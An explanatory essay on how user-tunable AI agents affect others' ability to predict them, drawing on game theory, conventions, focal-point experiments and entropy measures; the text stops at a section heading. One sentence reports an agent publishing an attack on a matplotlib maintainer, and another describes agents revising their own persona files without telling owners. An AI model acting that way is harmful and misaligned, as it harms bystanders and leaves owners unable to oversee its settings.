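# Customizable values and mutual predictability among AI agents

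## What users can tune in an AI agent and who has to predict the result

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal for someone by taking actions such as sending messages, editing files, booking rooms and buying things. Many agents let users change how they do this, from how warmly they write to how they prioritize competing goals. These changes help an agent suit its user, but they can also make it harder for everyone else, including other people's agents, to predict what it will do.

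Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, have agents that keep their calendars. Both need the same meeting room on Thursday. The room is free at 10:00 and 14:00, and both prefer 10:00. Each agent may send the booking system one request, without seeing the other's. If both ask for the same time, the system rejects both requests, and other teams take the room before the agents can try again.

Ben's agent therefore has to estimate whether Ana's will hold out for 10:00 or settle for 14:00. That depends on how Ana has set up her agent, which only her side knows. She may have told it to be accommodating with colleagues, or to put this meeting above everything else that week. She may let it accept a second-best slot on its own, or require it to check with her first. Ana's agent faces the same unknowns about Ben's. Each agent also has to estimate what the other expects, because an agent that expects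 its counterpart to insist has good reason to give way. If both give way and settle for 14:00, they clash there instead.

### The layers of tuning

Most current AI agents make decisions using a large language model (LLM), software that has learned to read and write from huge amounts of text. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a central controller that gives the agent its memory and its ability to make decisions. One example is dots, the agents OpenAI launched inside ChatGPT in the autumn of 2026. A dot runs in the cloud on its own virtual computer and keeps working between conversations. On December 2, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), so agents of this kind are no longer only for specialists.

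Users can customize an AI agent at several levels. The simplest is the preset, a named bundle of settings that a user picks as a whole. ChatGPT offers a default personality and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. According to OpenAI, the choice affects only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes finer controls that let users raise or lower warmth, enthusiasm, and the use of emoji, headers and lists. Someone who turns warmth down should get an equally long and complete answer in a more neutral tone.

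None of this should change Ana's booking. Still, presets meant to change only tone can change the substance a little, even in the sample answers that OpenAI publishes to illustrate them. Asked whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the default style answers "Technically… maybe", Efficient "Possible but limited" and Candid "not really". A person who acted on the opening words would act differently in each case. This is weak evidence, because it is one set of samples on a joke question and the same model may well vary that much between runs. But it is enough reason to test a preset's effect on decisions before classing it as harmless.

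Tone can also lead a counterpart to mispredict an agent's choice, even when the tone setting doesn't change that choice. Suppose Ana's agent writes warmly but never gives up a slot. Ben's agent may read the warmth as a sign of flexibility, ask for 10:00, and clash with Ana's agent.

Users can tune an agent more deeply with written instructions. The custom instructions in ChatGPT take free text, and OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) suggests using them for tone, level of detail and areas of focus. But free text has no natural range, so users could also enter a rule about choices, such as "never give up a morning slot". Dots take custom rules too, and Digital Matters' practical guide *How to Set Up a ChatGPT Dot* (2026) advises people to write theirs before the first real task. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, Amanda Caswell distinguishes between a Dot finding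 a better deal on her internet bill and signing her up with a new provider, which is the distinction such rules have to capture.

Users also set permissions at this level, choosing what a dot may do on its own, as OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that his dot started with access only to its own computer and asked for more tools as his tasks required them. Purchases have stricter controls. OpenAI's *release notes* (2026) describe a feature, rolling out gradually to some American subscribers in November, that has the user review the merchant, items, total and card, then authorize payment with a face or fingerprint scan. Permissions also affect an agent's counterparts, because an agent waiting for its user's fingerprint cannot commit when the other side needs an answer.

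Persona files are a more durable form of written instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, keeps a folder of text files that the user can edit. At the start of each session, OpenClaw copies them into the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's messages. One of these files, SOUL.md, is officially for voice. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* lists tone, opinions, brevity, humor, boundaries and bluntness as suitable contents, and assigns operating rules to a second file, AGENTS.md. OpenClaw's *agent workspace* page describes AGENTS.md as a good place for rules, priorities and "how to behave" details.

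In practice the two files overlap. The default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes rules of conduct, such as asking before acting externally when in doubt and being bold with internal work like reading and organizing. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* page describes SOUL.md as holding "behavioral rules" along with personality and tone, and Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's account of the agents it runs, also puts values in it. Whether users can freely change a line in a persona file therefore has to depend on how that line affects the agent's choices, since the file's name doesn't guarantee that it affects only style.

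Retraining is the deepest way to change an agent, though few users will ever do it. If a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) are public, a capable user can train it further on new examples and change almost anything about it, including its dispositions. No file describes the change in words, so even full disclosure of the agent's instructions would not reveal it.

The layers also interact. OpenAI warns that saved memories and custom instructions can override a preset's visible traits, so knowing that Ana picked Friendly is little help in predicting what her agent will do. Settings can also change, so a counterpart who knew Ana's exact settings on Wednesday could be wrong about them on Thursday. Hermes, another agent, made by Nous Research, reads a SOUL.md file. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that an edit to this file takes effect only when the user starts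 a new session, while a separate command temporarily applies another personality over the current one.

Other products differ in what they let users change. *Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA* (El Plural, June 2026), a Spanish newspaper's guide, covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity. It reports that some have permanent settings, while others respond better to instructions, projects or well-written prompts. Employers can limit users' choices further. For example, OpenAI sells teams shared agents that operate within permissions and controls the organization sets. Every developer also has its own rules on what users may change.

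### Who has to predict the agent

Ana is the best placed to predict what her agent will do, because she wrote its instructions, sees its requests for approval, and can read a record of its actions. But she can still miss things. Dots learn their users' preferences over time, and a learned preference is harder to inspect than a written one. OpenClaw's default persona file encourages the agent to revise the file over time and instructs it to tell the user about any change. If the agent doesn't send that message, or the owner misses it, the owner won't know that the agent now has settings no person chose.

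Ben and his agent are counterparts, meaning that they deal with Ana's agent directly and must anticipate what it will do. They see its messages, how fast it replies, its past actions, and its name. A dot's default handle combines the user's name with the word "dot", and Digital Matters recommends a plain name such as "Membership dot" for one that posts in a shared channel, so that coworkers recognize it. From the name, Ben can learn whose agent he is facing and perhaps what job it does, but not how readily it yields.

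Familiarity with an agent can even mislead people. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), users have been able to share scheduled tasks, which ChatGPT runs at set times, and each recipient can customize the instructions and run an independent copy. Two colleagues may therefore run what looks like the same task under different instructions. Someone who has learned how one copy behaves will then expect the wrong behavior from the other.

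Bystanders are people affected by an agent they never agreed to deal with. In one of OpenAI's examples of everyday use, a dot notices a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps the organizer rearrange the shifts. Only the organizer chose the dot, and the volunteers whose shifts moved may see only a new timetable. Other members of a group chat where somebody's agent posts are also bystanders. So was a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib when a stranger's agent published an attack on him for rejecting its code. Bystanders often cannot tell whether an agent is involved or whose it is, and they have no earlier dealings with it to learn from.

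These differences matter to a person setting limits, because Ben may not understand a setting that Ana understands perfectly. Even if Ben could learn it after ten meetings, it may still surprise a bystander who meets the agent once.

### Left or right

Driving is the simplest case in which the outcome depends entirely on predicting the other party. Two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each driver can keep left or keep right. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass safely and each gets 1. Otherwise they block each other or collide, and each gets 0. In each cell of the table, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

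| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Economists call a pattern of actions an equilibrium if no party gains by departing from it alone. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria because a driver who switches sides alone gets 0 instead of 1. A coordination game is an interaction like this one, with more than one equilibrium and in which each party's best action depends on what the others do.

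If driver A thinks driver B will keep left with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is *p* for keeping left and 1 − *p* for keeping right, so A should keep left whenever *p* is above one half. A can expect a payoff of 1 by keeping left when *p* = 1, but only ½ on either side when *p* = ½. The expected payoff falls only because A is less able to predict B.

Countries get *p* close to 1 through conventions. A convention is a regular way of acting that each party follows because it expects the others to, even though another way would also have worked. Sweden drove on the left until one morning in September 1967, when the whole country switched to the right. Neither side is better in itself, but a Swede who had switched alone the day before would have risked a collision.

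Ana and Ben's booking is also a coordination game, with two differences. It goes well when the agents do different things, one holding out for 10:00 and the other settling for 14:00, and each user would prefer the other's agent to settle. Offices have conventions for this, such as letting whoever asked first keep the slot. Such a convention works only as long as each agent can count on the other to follow it, and a user who can tune an agent may be able to make it stop following the convention.

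### What the loss consists of

How much less accurately do others predict an agent when its settings vary and others don't know what they are, and what harm results? These questions need separate answers, as some invented numbers for the booking illustrate.

Suppose 10:00 is worth 3 to either user, 14:00 is worth 2, and a clash is worth 0. Half of all users have set their agents to always hold out for 10:00, and the other half have set theirs to always settle for 14:00. Ben's agent instead picks the best reply to what it expects Ana's agent to do. If it can see the setting of Ana's agent, it always predicts correctly. It settles when Ana's agent holds out, which gives Ben 2, and holds out when Ana's agent settles, which gives him 3. Ben and Ana each average 2.5.

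If the setting is hidden from Ben's agent, the agent guesses it correctly only half the time. Holding out then earns it ½ × 3 = 1.5 on average and settling earns ½ × 2 = 1, so it holds out, and half of all bookings end in a clash. Ben's average falls from 2.5 to 1.5. Ana's falls further, to 1, because she now gets nothing whenever her agent is unyielding.

The settings vary equally in both cases, so the whole loss comes from hiding them. In this example, the person who tuned the agent loses more from the secrecy than the person who had to guess, though other numbers would divide the loss differently. If a dozen rooms were free, Ben's agent would predict no better, but the error would do almost no harm.

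Agents with different values can behave the same way, as Tzeng and Dignum (2025) point out in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*. One user may set an agent to yield out of kindness and another to finish quickly, but Ben needs to know only that it yields. Tzeng and Dignum also argue that aligning agents one at a time is not sufficient where people's values differ and often conflict, as they normally do when people share a calendar. Research has been slow to address individual users' values. Zeng and colleagues reviewed more than 200 publications on values in multi-agent systems and sorted values into universal, national or industrial, and organizational ones, but they expressly left out individual values, which are the ones users tune.

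Whoever sets the limits should first consider the kind of interaction, because a limit that works for one kind can do serious harm in another. On the road, giving every car the same fixed setting solves the problem. In the booking system, giving every agent the same setting, whether to hold out or to settle, would make each agent perfectly predictable but cause a clash at every booking. A shared rule that gives the two agents different roles, such as first come, first served, would help there.

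The next step is to measure the loss, including both the wrong predictions and the harm they do to users, counterparts and bystanders. The step after that is to find the settings that cause the loss. There may be only a few, and their labels are a poor guide to which ones they are. It makes sense to choose between restricting a setting and disclosing it only once these steps are done. In the example, disclosure would recover the whole loss and leave Ana free to choose her settings, provided that Ben's agent can rely on what is disclosed.

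## How a convention holds among agents with different values, and when it fails

First come, first served would keep Ana's and Ben's agents from clashing over the meeting room, even if nobody enforced it, because each agent does best by following the rule as long as the other does. The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how such rules can last without a formal agreement. His account helps show how much agents' values can differ before such a rule fails.

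### What keeps a convention going

Lewis gives an example from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to be cut off after three minutes. If both people redialed, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call stayed disconnected. Residents came to expect the original caller to redial while the other person waited. A rule that the older person should redial, or the person who had received the call, would have worked almost as well. Newcomers were told the rule or learned it from experience, and it lasted about a decade, until the cutoff ended.

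In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) discusses, Lewis counts a regular way of acting in a recurring situation as a convention if:

- everyone follows it;
- everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all follow it, provided that at least all but one do;
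- there is a rival regularity that everyone would prefer all to follow on the same terms, and nobody could follow both.

These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

The expectations sustain themselves, because each time an original caller redials, people have more reason to expect it next time and so more reason to wait. Lewis shows that how confident a party must be before it does its part depends on the payoffs. In one of his games, matching on option 1 pays each player 3, and matching on option 2 pays each player 1. A player who chooses option 1 while the partner chooses option 2 loses 26, while one who chooses option 2 alone loses nothing. If *p* is the chance that the partner chooses option 1, then choosing it is worthwhile only if 3*p*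 − 26(1 − *p*) is more than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above 0.9. A user who makes an agent more averse to being let down therefore raises the confidence it needs. The agent may then abandon a convention that it still prefers, because it is only 85% sure that its counterpart will follow it.

Past behavior helps agents coordinate only if they all draw the same lesson from it. Suppose a call between two people cuts out and the one who made it redials. The next day the other person makes the call, and it cuts out again. As Lewis points out, the first success supports two conflicting rules, "the original caller redials" and "the same person redials as last time". A variety of past cases normally shows which rule people are following, but tuning agents' values makes those cases harder to interpret. If Ana's agent gives up a slot that Ben's agent asked for first, it may be following first come, first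 served, or it may have an accommodating setting. Next week, when Ana's agent asks first, it would keep the slot if it is following the rule but might give it up if it is accommodating.

### Shared expectations without shared values

The condition about similar preferences covers only preferences about what the parties do in the situation at hand, so agents with very different settings can still meet it. Lewis wanted the parties' interests there to coincide more than they conflict. In one example, two people want to meet but have slightly different favorite places. Their payoffs from the same outcome differ by at most 0.5, while payoffs from different outcomes differ by as much as 1.5. An ambulance driver and a tourist want very different things from a road, but both would much rather pass each other safely than collide.

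Lewis also left the condition out of his revised 1975 definition, whose requirements the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. Under that definition, each party's belief that the others conform must give that party a reason to conform too, but different parties can have different reasons.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues go further in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), arguing that whole societies work without shared objectives because they have ways of preventing and resolving conflict. They define a convention as a pattern of behavior that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. On this view, an agent could follow a convention by imitation, without working out what anyone expects. That would make some conventions more stable than Lewis's account implies. An agent that copies what others usually do may keep doing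 so after its user's priorities change, whereas one that recalculates each time will leave the convention once its settings make leaving worthwhile.

### Focal points and small conflicts of interest

Parties with no precedent can still coordinate if one option, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, stands out to all of them. In the 1950s he asked people, many of them Yale students, where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A large share chose the information desk at Grand Central Station. Schelling explained in an interview with the Richmond Fed that students at men's and women's colleges in New England often met in New York for dates, and all their trains went to Grand Central. When he later asked new students the same question, they almost never gave that answer.

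A shared background can therefore help people find each other in New York even if they want quite different evenings, and people with the same wishes may fail without it. The American Economic Association makes a similar point about New Yorkers who live in different parts of the city or never take trains through the station. Lewis notes that even an option that stands out for being uniquely bad could work as a focal point, provided that everyone notices it and expects the others to.

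*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested whether focal points still work when the two parties want slightly different things. In an unpaid questionnaire, people imagined being paired with a University of Chicago student. Each would go either to the famous Sears Tower or to the lesser-known AT&T Building across the street. In the basic version, each would receive $100 if they chose the same building and nothing otherwise. In other versions, player 2 would receive slightly more than player 1 if both chose the Sears Tower, and slightly less if both chose the AT&T Building.

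Crawford and colleagues then ran a version for real money. According to their published instructions, they paired members of a class at random and anonymously, and each person circled X or Y. In the basic version, matching on either letter paid each player $5. X was the more salient letter. In the unequal versions, matching on X paid player 2 more, and matching on Y paid player 1 more.

The table gives the payoffs for matching on the focal option, the share of each group that chose it, and the chance that a random pair would match. The payoffs for matching on the other option are the same two amounts, swapped.

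| Version | Player 1 and player 2 receive | Player 1s choosing it | Player 2s choosing it | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sears, unpaid | $100, $100 | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Sears, unpaid | $100, $101 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Sears, unpaid | $100, $110 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X, paid | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| X, paid | $5, $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| X, paid | $5, $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
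| X, paid | $5, $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

In the paid games, a difference of ten cents cut the chance of a match from 64% to 38%, which is worse than if everyone had tossed a coin. Players failed to match at ten cents because most chose the option that was better for their partner, and at a dollar or more because most chose the one that was better for themselves.

*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (2013), a review that Crawford co-wrote, explains this with players who start from a naive guess, that their partner leans toward whichever option pays the partner more, and reason only a step or two beyond it. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will choose X with probability *q*. Choosing X is then worth 5*q* to player 1, and choosing Y is worth 5.10(1 − *q*), so player 1 should give way and choose X if *q* is above 0.505. When Y pays player 1 $6, the threshold rises to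 0.545. A player who puts *q* at 0.52 therefore gives way over ten cents but holds out over a dollar. The partner reasons in the same way, so they fail to coordinate in both cases, because both give way over ten cents and both hold out over a dollar. Ana's and Ben's agents could fail in the same two ways, by both settling for 14:00 or both holding out for 10:00.

Higher stakes don't seem to solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen found in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (2015) that larger stakes led more people to choose the focal option when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference to coordination when they were unequal. People coordinated somewhat better in Schelling's own informal trial. In a game where matching on heads favored one player and matching on tails the other, 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other chose heads, which gives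 a 58% chance of a match. So the size of the effect may depend on the labels and the people. These were also single choices without feedback, and a group that plays repeatedly can build up precedents.

In the experiments, both players knew exactly what the other stood to gain, so secrecy cannot explain why they failed. In the booking example with hidden settings, disclosure helped because Ben's agent learned whether Ana's agent would always hold out or always settle. If Ben's agent had learned only that Ana slightly preferred 10:00, both agents would still have had to guess which of them would give way.

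### A signal can settle who gives way

Another remedy is a signal that both parties can see. Suppose two people want to have dinner together, but one prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. Each gets 2 for meeting at their own favorite, 1 for meeting at the other's, and 0 for not meeting. In two equilibria, they always meet at the same restaurant, which favors one of them. In a third, each independently goes to their own favorite with probability 2/3. This treats them equally, but they often miss each other, and each averages only 2/3, less than the 1 they would get by always meeting at the other's favorite.

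They do much better if both go to Luigi's when a shared coin lands heads and to Fabio's when it lands tails. Each then averages 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it. The game theorist Robert Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium, in which each party follows a signal and none would gain by being the only one to depart from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf treat conventions in general as equilibria of this kind, with drivers at a traffic light as an example.

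Two drivers who reach a crossing together both want to go first. If one has a green light and the other a red one, the driver facing red expects the cross traffic to move and does best to stop. One may be late for work and the other out for a drive, but neither needs to know this about the other, because each can predict from the light what the other will do. The convention fails only when a driver would rather risk a crash than wait.

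A booking system could do the same for Ana and Ben. For each of them, 10:00 is worth 3, 14:00 is worth 2, and a clash is worth 0. Without a signal, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each agent ask for 10:00 with probability 3/5. The agents then clash 52% of the time, and each user averages 1.2. If the system tossed a coin and told both agents which of them should take 10:00, they would never clash, and each user would average 2.5. Both users could still tune their agents in many ways without upsetting this arrangement. But if Ben came to regard a 14:00 meeting as worse than no meeting at all, his agent would have reason to ignore the coin whenever it assigned him 14:00.

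An agent might also accept a signal because following it brings better outcomes on average, even though the agent would sometimes prefer to disobey after seeing the result of the toss. Skyrms calls this arrangement a quasi-convention, and it is less stable because of that preference. A rule that kept users from overriding their agents after the toss could make it hold.

### How populations settle and switch

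H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) models how a convention arises in a population without anyone planning it. In each period, players drawn at random from a large population play a game. Each looks at a sample of what others did recently and chooses the best reply to it. Over time, chance runs of similar choices tip the samples one way, and in coordination games, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, everyone ends up doing the same thing.

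Young then lets players occasionally make mistakes or experiment. Most mistakes have no lasting effect, because the old convention is still the best reply to what the other players have sampled. But if enough mistakes happen close together, the rival action becomes the best reply and the population switches. Over the very long run, if mistakes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in whichever convention takes the most mistakes to upset.

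In games with two options, the convention a population mostly settles on may not be the one that pays best. In Lewis's game with the loss of 26, a convention on the option that pays 3 breaks down once slightly more than 10% of players stray from it, while a convention on the option that pays 1 survives until about 90% do. Young's population would therefore mostly settle on the option that pays 1.

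In Young's model, agents make mistakes independently, so in a large population it would normally take an extremely long time for enough mistakes to coincide. Mistakes among AI agents need not be independent. If a third of a company's agents use the same preset and the preset's developer changes how readily it yields, all of those agents may leave a convention overnight.

### How much difference a convention can absorb

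An invented model shows how a convention can break down as users' tastes become more varied. Suppose a company's agents can agree on meeting changes in the shared calendar (A) or in a group chat (B). Agents meet in random pairs, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses B also gets *b*, a private taste that its user can set, whether or not the choices match. A negative *b* means the user prefers the calendar.

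If a share *p* of agents plays A, an agent can expect *p* from playing A and 1 − *p* + *b* from playing B, so it plays A when *b* is at most 2*p* − 1. When everyone plays A, *p* is 1, and an agent switches to B only if its taste *b* is above 1, which means its user cares more about using the chat than about reaching the other agent.

Suppose users' tastes are spread evenly from −*m* to *m*, so that a larger *m* means more freedom to differ. As long as *m* is below 1, no agent has a strong enough taste to leave the convention on A. Raising *m* from 0 to 0.9 therefore does not reduce the number of matches.

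Once *m* is above 1, the agents with the strongest taste for chat leave A. That makes A less useful, so agents with slightly weaker tastes follow. If all agents revise their choices at once each round, the share playing A goes from *p* to ½ + (*p* − ½)/*m*. The share moves closer to one half every round, and at an even split only 50% of meetings match. With *m* at 1.25, for example, the share falls from 100% to 90%, then 82%, then about 76%.

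This can be hard to notice early on. When *m* is 1.01, 99% of meetings still match after the first round, and the share on A takes 162 rounds to fall to 60%. Someone who widened the range slightly and checked after one round would probably conclude that the change was harmless.

Users also gain something by following their tastes. Under the convention, each agent gets 1. After an even split, agents match half the time, and the half that plays B has an average taste of *m*/2, so the average payoff is ½ + *m*/4. This is only about 0.75 just above the threshold, but when tastes are strong enough that *m* is above 2, it exceeds 1, and users in total gain more from following their tastes than they lose in coordination. However, the gains go to users with a strong taste for chat, while those who would have been happy with the calendar get half of what they had.

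Suppose that tastes are spread evenly from 0 to *m*, with *m* below 1, so that nobody prefers the calendar. The convention on A can still survive, because no agent wants to be the only one to leave. If some agents stray for one round, perhaps because of a faulty update, the others return to A only if the share that strayed is below (1 − *m*)/(2 − *m*). This threshold falls as *m* grows, so the convention becomes more fragile.

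At *m* = 0.5, this limit is one third. If 30% of agents stray, 80% play A in the next round and all do in the round after. If 40% stray, only 40% play A in the next round and none do after that. At *m* = 0.8, the limit is one sixth.

Agents whose users have fixed them on B damage the convention more than agents that deviate from it for one round, because they never return to it. The convention survives among the other agents only while the fixed agents' share is at most (1 − *m*)/2.

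| Strongest taste for B (*m*) | Temporary strays needed to end the convention | Share fixed on B that it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 5% |

With one-sided tastes, when the convention on A breaks down, a new one forms on B, which every user likes at least as well. The company loses some matches during the switch and then coordinates fully again. The old convention may have lasted too long. With tastes on both sides and *m* above 1, no new convention replaces the old one, and the loss is permanent.

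Loss can therefore appear suddenly at a threshold instead of growing steadily with the freedom to customize. A range of settings that has caused no trouble so far may be far from the threshold or just short of it, and the match rate alone is not enough to tell which.

The model makes several assumptions:

- The population is large, and agents meet at random.
- Every agent knows the current share playing A and picks its best reply.
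- Agents cannot communicate, or recognize a counterpart they have met before.
- All of them value a match equally.
- Nobody punishes an agent for leaving the convention.

Some of these make the convention look weaker than it would be in practice. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that Lewis's definition leaves out the sense that people *should* follow conventions, and other critics point out that people reproach those who break them. Lewis had anticipated such objections, arguing in his book that conventions tend to become norms because breaking one frustrates other people's preferences. In the model, a penalty of 0.2 for playing B would raise the threshold for *m* from 1 to 1.2. Agents that recognized each other could also remember who uses the chat and meet them there.

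The sharp threshold depends on tastes being spread evenly. If they follow a bell curve centered on zero, even a narrow curve includes a few users with extreme tastes, so a few agents stray from the start. When the standard deviation of tastes is 0.3, a population that started on A matches 99.9% of the time once it settles. At 0.5 it matches 94% of the time, at 0.7 about 70%, and at 0.8 only 50%. Matching declines gradually, but the same increase in freedom reduces it much more at the upper end of this range than at the lower end.

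### Games in which tuning matters differently

The calendar and the chat form a pure coordination game, in which the parties mainly need to match. Other interactions reward different things, and a setting that helps in one can hurt in another. The table gives invented payoffs for five kinds of game, with player 1's payoff first in each pair. In chicken, A means yielding and B means going ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, A means cooperating and B means taking advantage.

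| Game | Both play A | 1 plays A, 2 plays B | 1 plays B, 2 plays A | Both play B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Conflict over which convention | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Chicken | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | −9, −9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Congestion | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In pure coordination, a user's taste does no harm until it is strong enough to change which option the agent picks. When tastes are weak, users also lose little from fixing one option for everyone.

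**Conflict over which convention.** As in the choice between Luigi's and Fabio's, both parties want a convention but disagree about which one. A fixed convention makes everyone predictable, but it always favors the same side, so users on the other side have a reason to tune their agents not to follow it. Flipping a shared coin or taking turns removes much of that reason.

**Chicken.** Suppose two cars approach a one-lane bridge, a kind of situation researchers have also used in a driving experiment. With the payoffs in the table, going ahead is worthwhile only if the other car is more than 90% likely to yield. If everyone knows that Ana's car never yields, the other cars do best by yielding to it, and Ana gets 2 each time. Each user therefore has a reason to choose an unyielding setting and advertise it. But if two such cars meet, each gets −9. Disclosing the settings makes the cars easier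 to predict, but it can also reward the users who choose the most aggressive ones.

Conventions can arise in similar contests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one from the economist Robert Sugden, in which whoever already has the disputed item fights for it and the other party yields. Each does best to follow this rule if the other does. But the rule isn't a convention in Lewis's original sense, because each party would prefer that the others yield even when the rule tells them to fight. Users who can tune their agents will therefore keep looking for ways to make everyone else yield.

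In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by taking advantage of the other, whatever the other does. Two agents that look out only for their own users are perfectly predictable, yet each gets 1 when both could have had 2. More predictability would not help them, but different values might. If a user tells an agent to care about the counterpart's payoff as much as the user's own, cooperating becomes the agent's best action. But if the other agent is selfish, the cooperating agent's user gets 0.

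Sugden argues that a convention of reciprocity can develop when the same parties meet repeatedly. For example, two academics who exchange houses every summer can each leave the other's house clean or messy, and under this convention each leaves it clean as long as the other does. The convention works only if each party can predict how the other will respond to bad treatment, so a user who makes an agent react erratically to it may undermine cooperation even if the agent is usually kind.

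In a **congestion** problem, the parties gain by acting differently, as when drivers choose between two roads and each hopes the others take the other road. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) includes dancing and the division of labor among situations that call for different actions. One dancer steps forward while the other steps back, for example. Lewis noted that different actions can still be described as following the same rule. In his Oberlin example, the caller redialed and the other person waited, but both followed "redial if and only if you made the call".

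In congestion games without such a rule, varied values can help. If the earlier model is reversed so that a pair gets 1 for choosing *different* places, an agent plays A when *b* is at most 1 − 2*p*. Suppose tastes are spread evenly from −*m* to *m*, 60% of agents start on A, and all agents revise at once. If *m* is 0.5, too many agents leave A together, and the share on A goes from 60% to 30%, then 90%, then 0%. After that, all agents switch options together each round and no pair succeeds. If *m* is 2, the swings die out and the population settles near an even split, so half of all pairs succeed. The swings die out whenever *m* is above 1, the same spread that destroys the convention in the matching game.

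The herding depends on agents revising their choices simultaneously. If they revised one at a time and saw the current share choosing each option, even identical agents would reach an even split. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can also diverge without communicating if they differ enough or can randomize reliably. However, the language models tested in the paper were worse than people at choosing different answers from each other, though better at choosing the same one.

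Their hiring example shows how sameness can lead to worse hires. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms each hire a quarter of the pool. Each firm's AI agent reads either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If the two agents read the same source, they make the same mistakes, and 69% of each firm's hires are highly productive. If they read different sources, their mistakes are less alike, and the figure rises to 73%.

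Variety is still a crude way to get agents to act differently. In the reversed model, half of all pairs succeed with variety, while all of them would succeed with a rule or signal that sent one agent of each pair to A and the other to B.

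## Measuring how much predictability tuning costs

Anyone with records of agents' actions can use information theory to measure how much less predictable tuning makes the agents. The harm from wrong predictions depends on the stakes of the task, so measuring it requires either a model of the payoffs or a test in which differently tuned agents interact.

### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a fact before learning it. Measured in bits, it is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the fact out. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a draw from four equally likely cards has 2 bits. An outcome with probability *p* adds *p* × log₂(1/*p*) to the entropy, so lopsided choices have low entropy. If an agent yields 90% of the time, its choice has only 0.47 bits of entropy, because predicting that it will yield is usually right.

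Let *A* be the action that a counterpart has to predict, *C* the context it can see, and *S* the agent's setting. H(A|C) is the counterpart's uncertainty about the action when it knows only the context, and H(A|C,S) is what remains when it knows the setting too. The predictability lost through hidden tuning is the difference:

I(A;S|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|C,S)

In the room booking with hidden settings, Ben's agent had 1 bit of uncertainty because Ana's agent was equally likely to hold out or settle. Knowing the setting removed that uncertainty, so the loss was 1 bit.

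Truthful disclosure recovers the whole loss, because it reduces the counterpart's uncertainty from H(A|C) to H(A|C,S). The uncertainty that remains comes from randomness in the agent's choices and from circumstances that only its own side can see. Full recovery also requires the counterpart to know how agents with the disclosed setting behave, since a preset's name is of little use to someone hearing it for the first time.

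The loss, I(A;S|C), is at most the entropy of the setting, because it also equals H(S|C) − H(S|C,A), which is how much an observer learns about the setting by watching the action. With four presets, that is at most 2 bits. If 97% of users keep the default and 1% choose each of the others, it is at most 0.24 bits. The loss also cannot exceed H(A|C), which is at most 1 bit when the action is a yes or no. For free-text instructions, only this second limit is much use, because users can write so many different things.

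The first ceiling also applies to a whole series of meetings. A counterpart that deals with the same agent repeatedly and learns from each meeting loses at most 2 bits in total to a choice of four presets, provided the user doesn't change the preset. If the agent meets a new counterpart each time, each one incurs the full loss of a first meeting.

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, applied the same measure to an agent's goal instead of its setting. They trained an agent, Alice, that knew the goal of a simple game, and rewarded it for either revealing or hiding the goal through its actions. Alice never trained with the second agent, Bob, which had to infer the goal by watching. Bob still earned more reward when Alice had learned to reveal the goal, and less when Alice had learned to hide it. Because the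 measure is the same in both directions, the settings that most surprise a stranger are also the ones a stranger can infer fastest from an agent's behavior.

### Four presets at a junction

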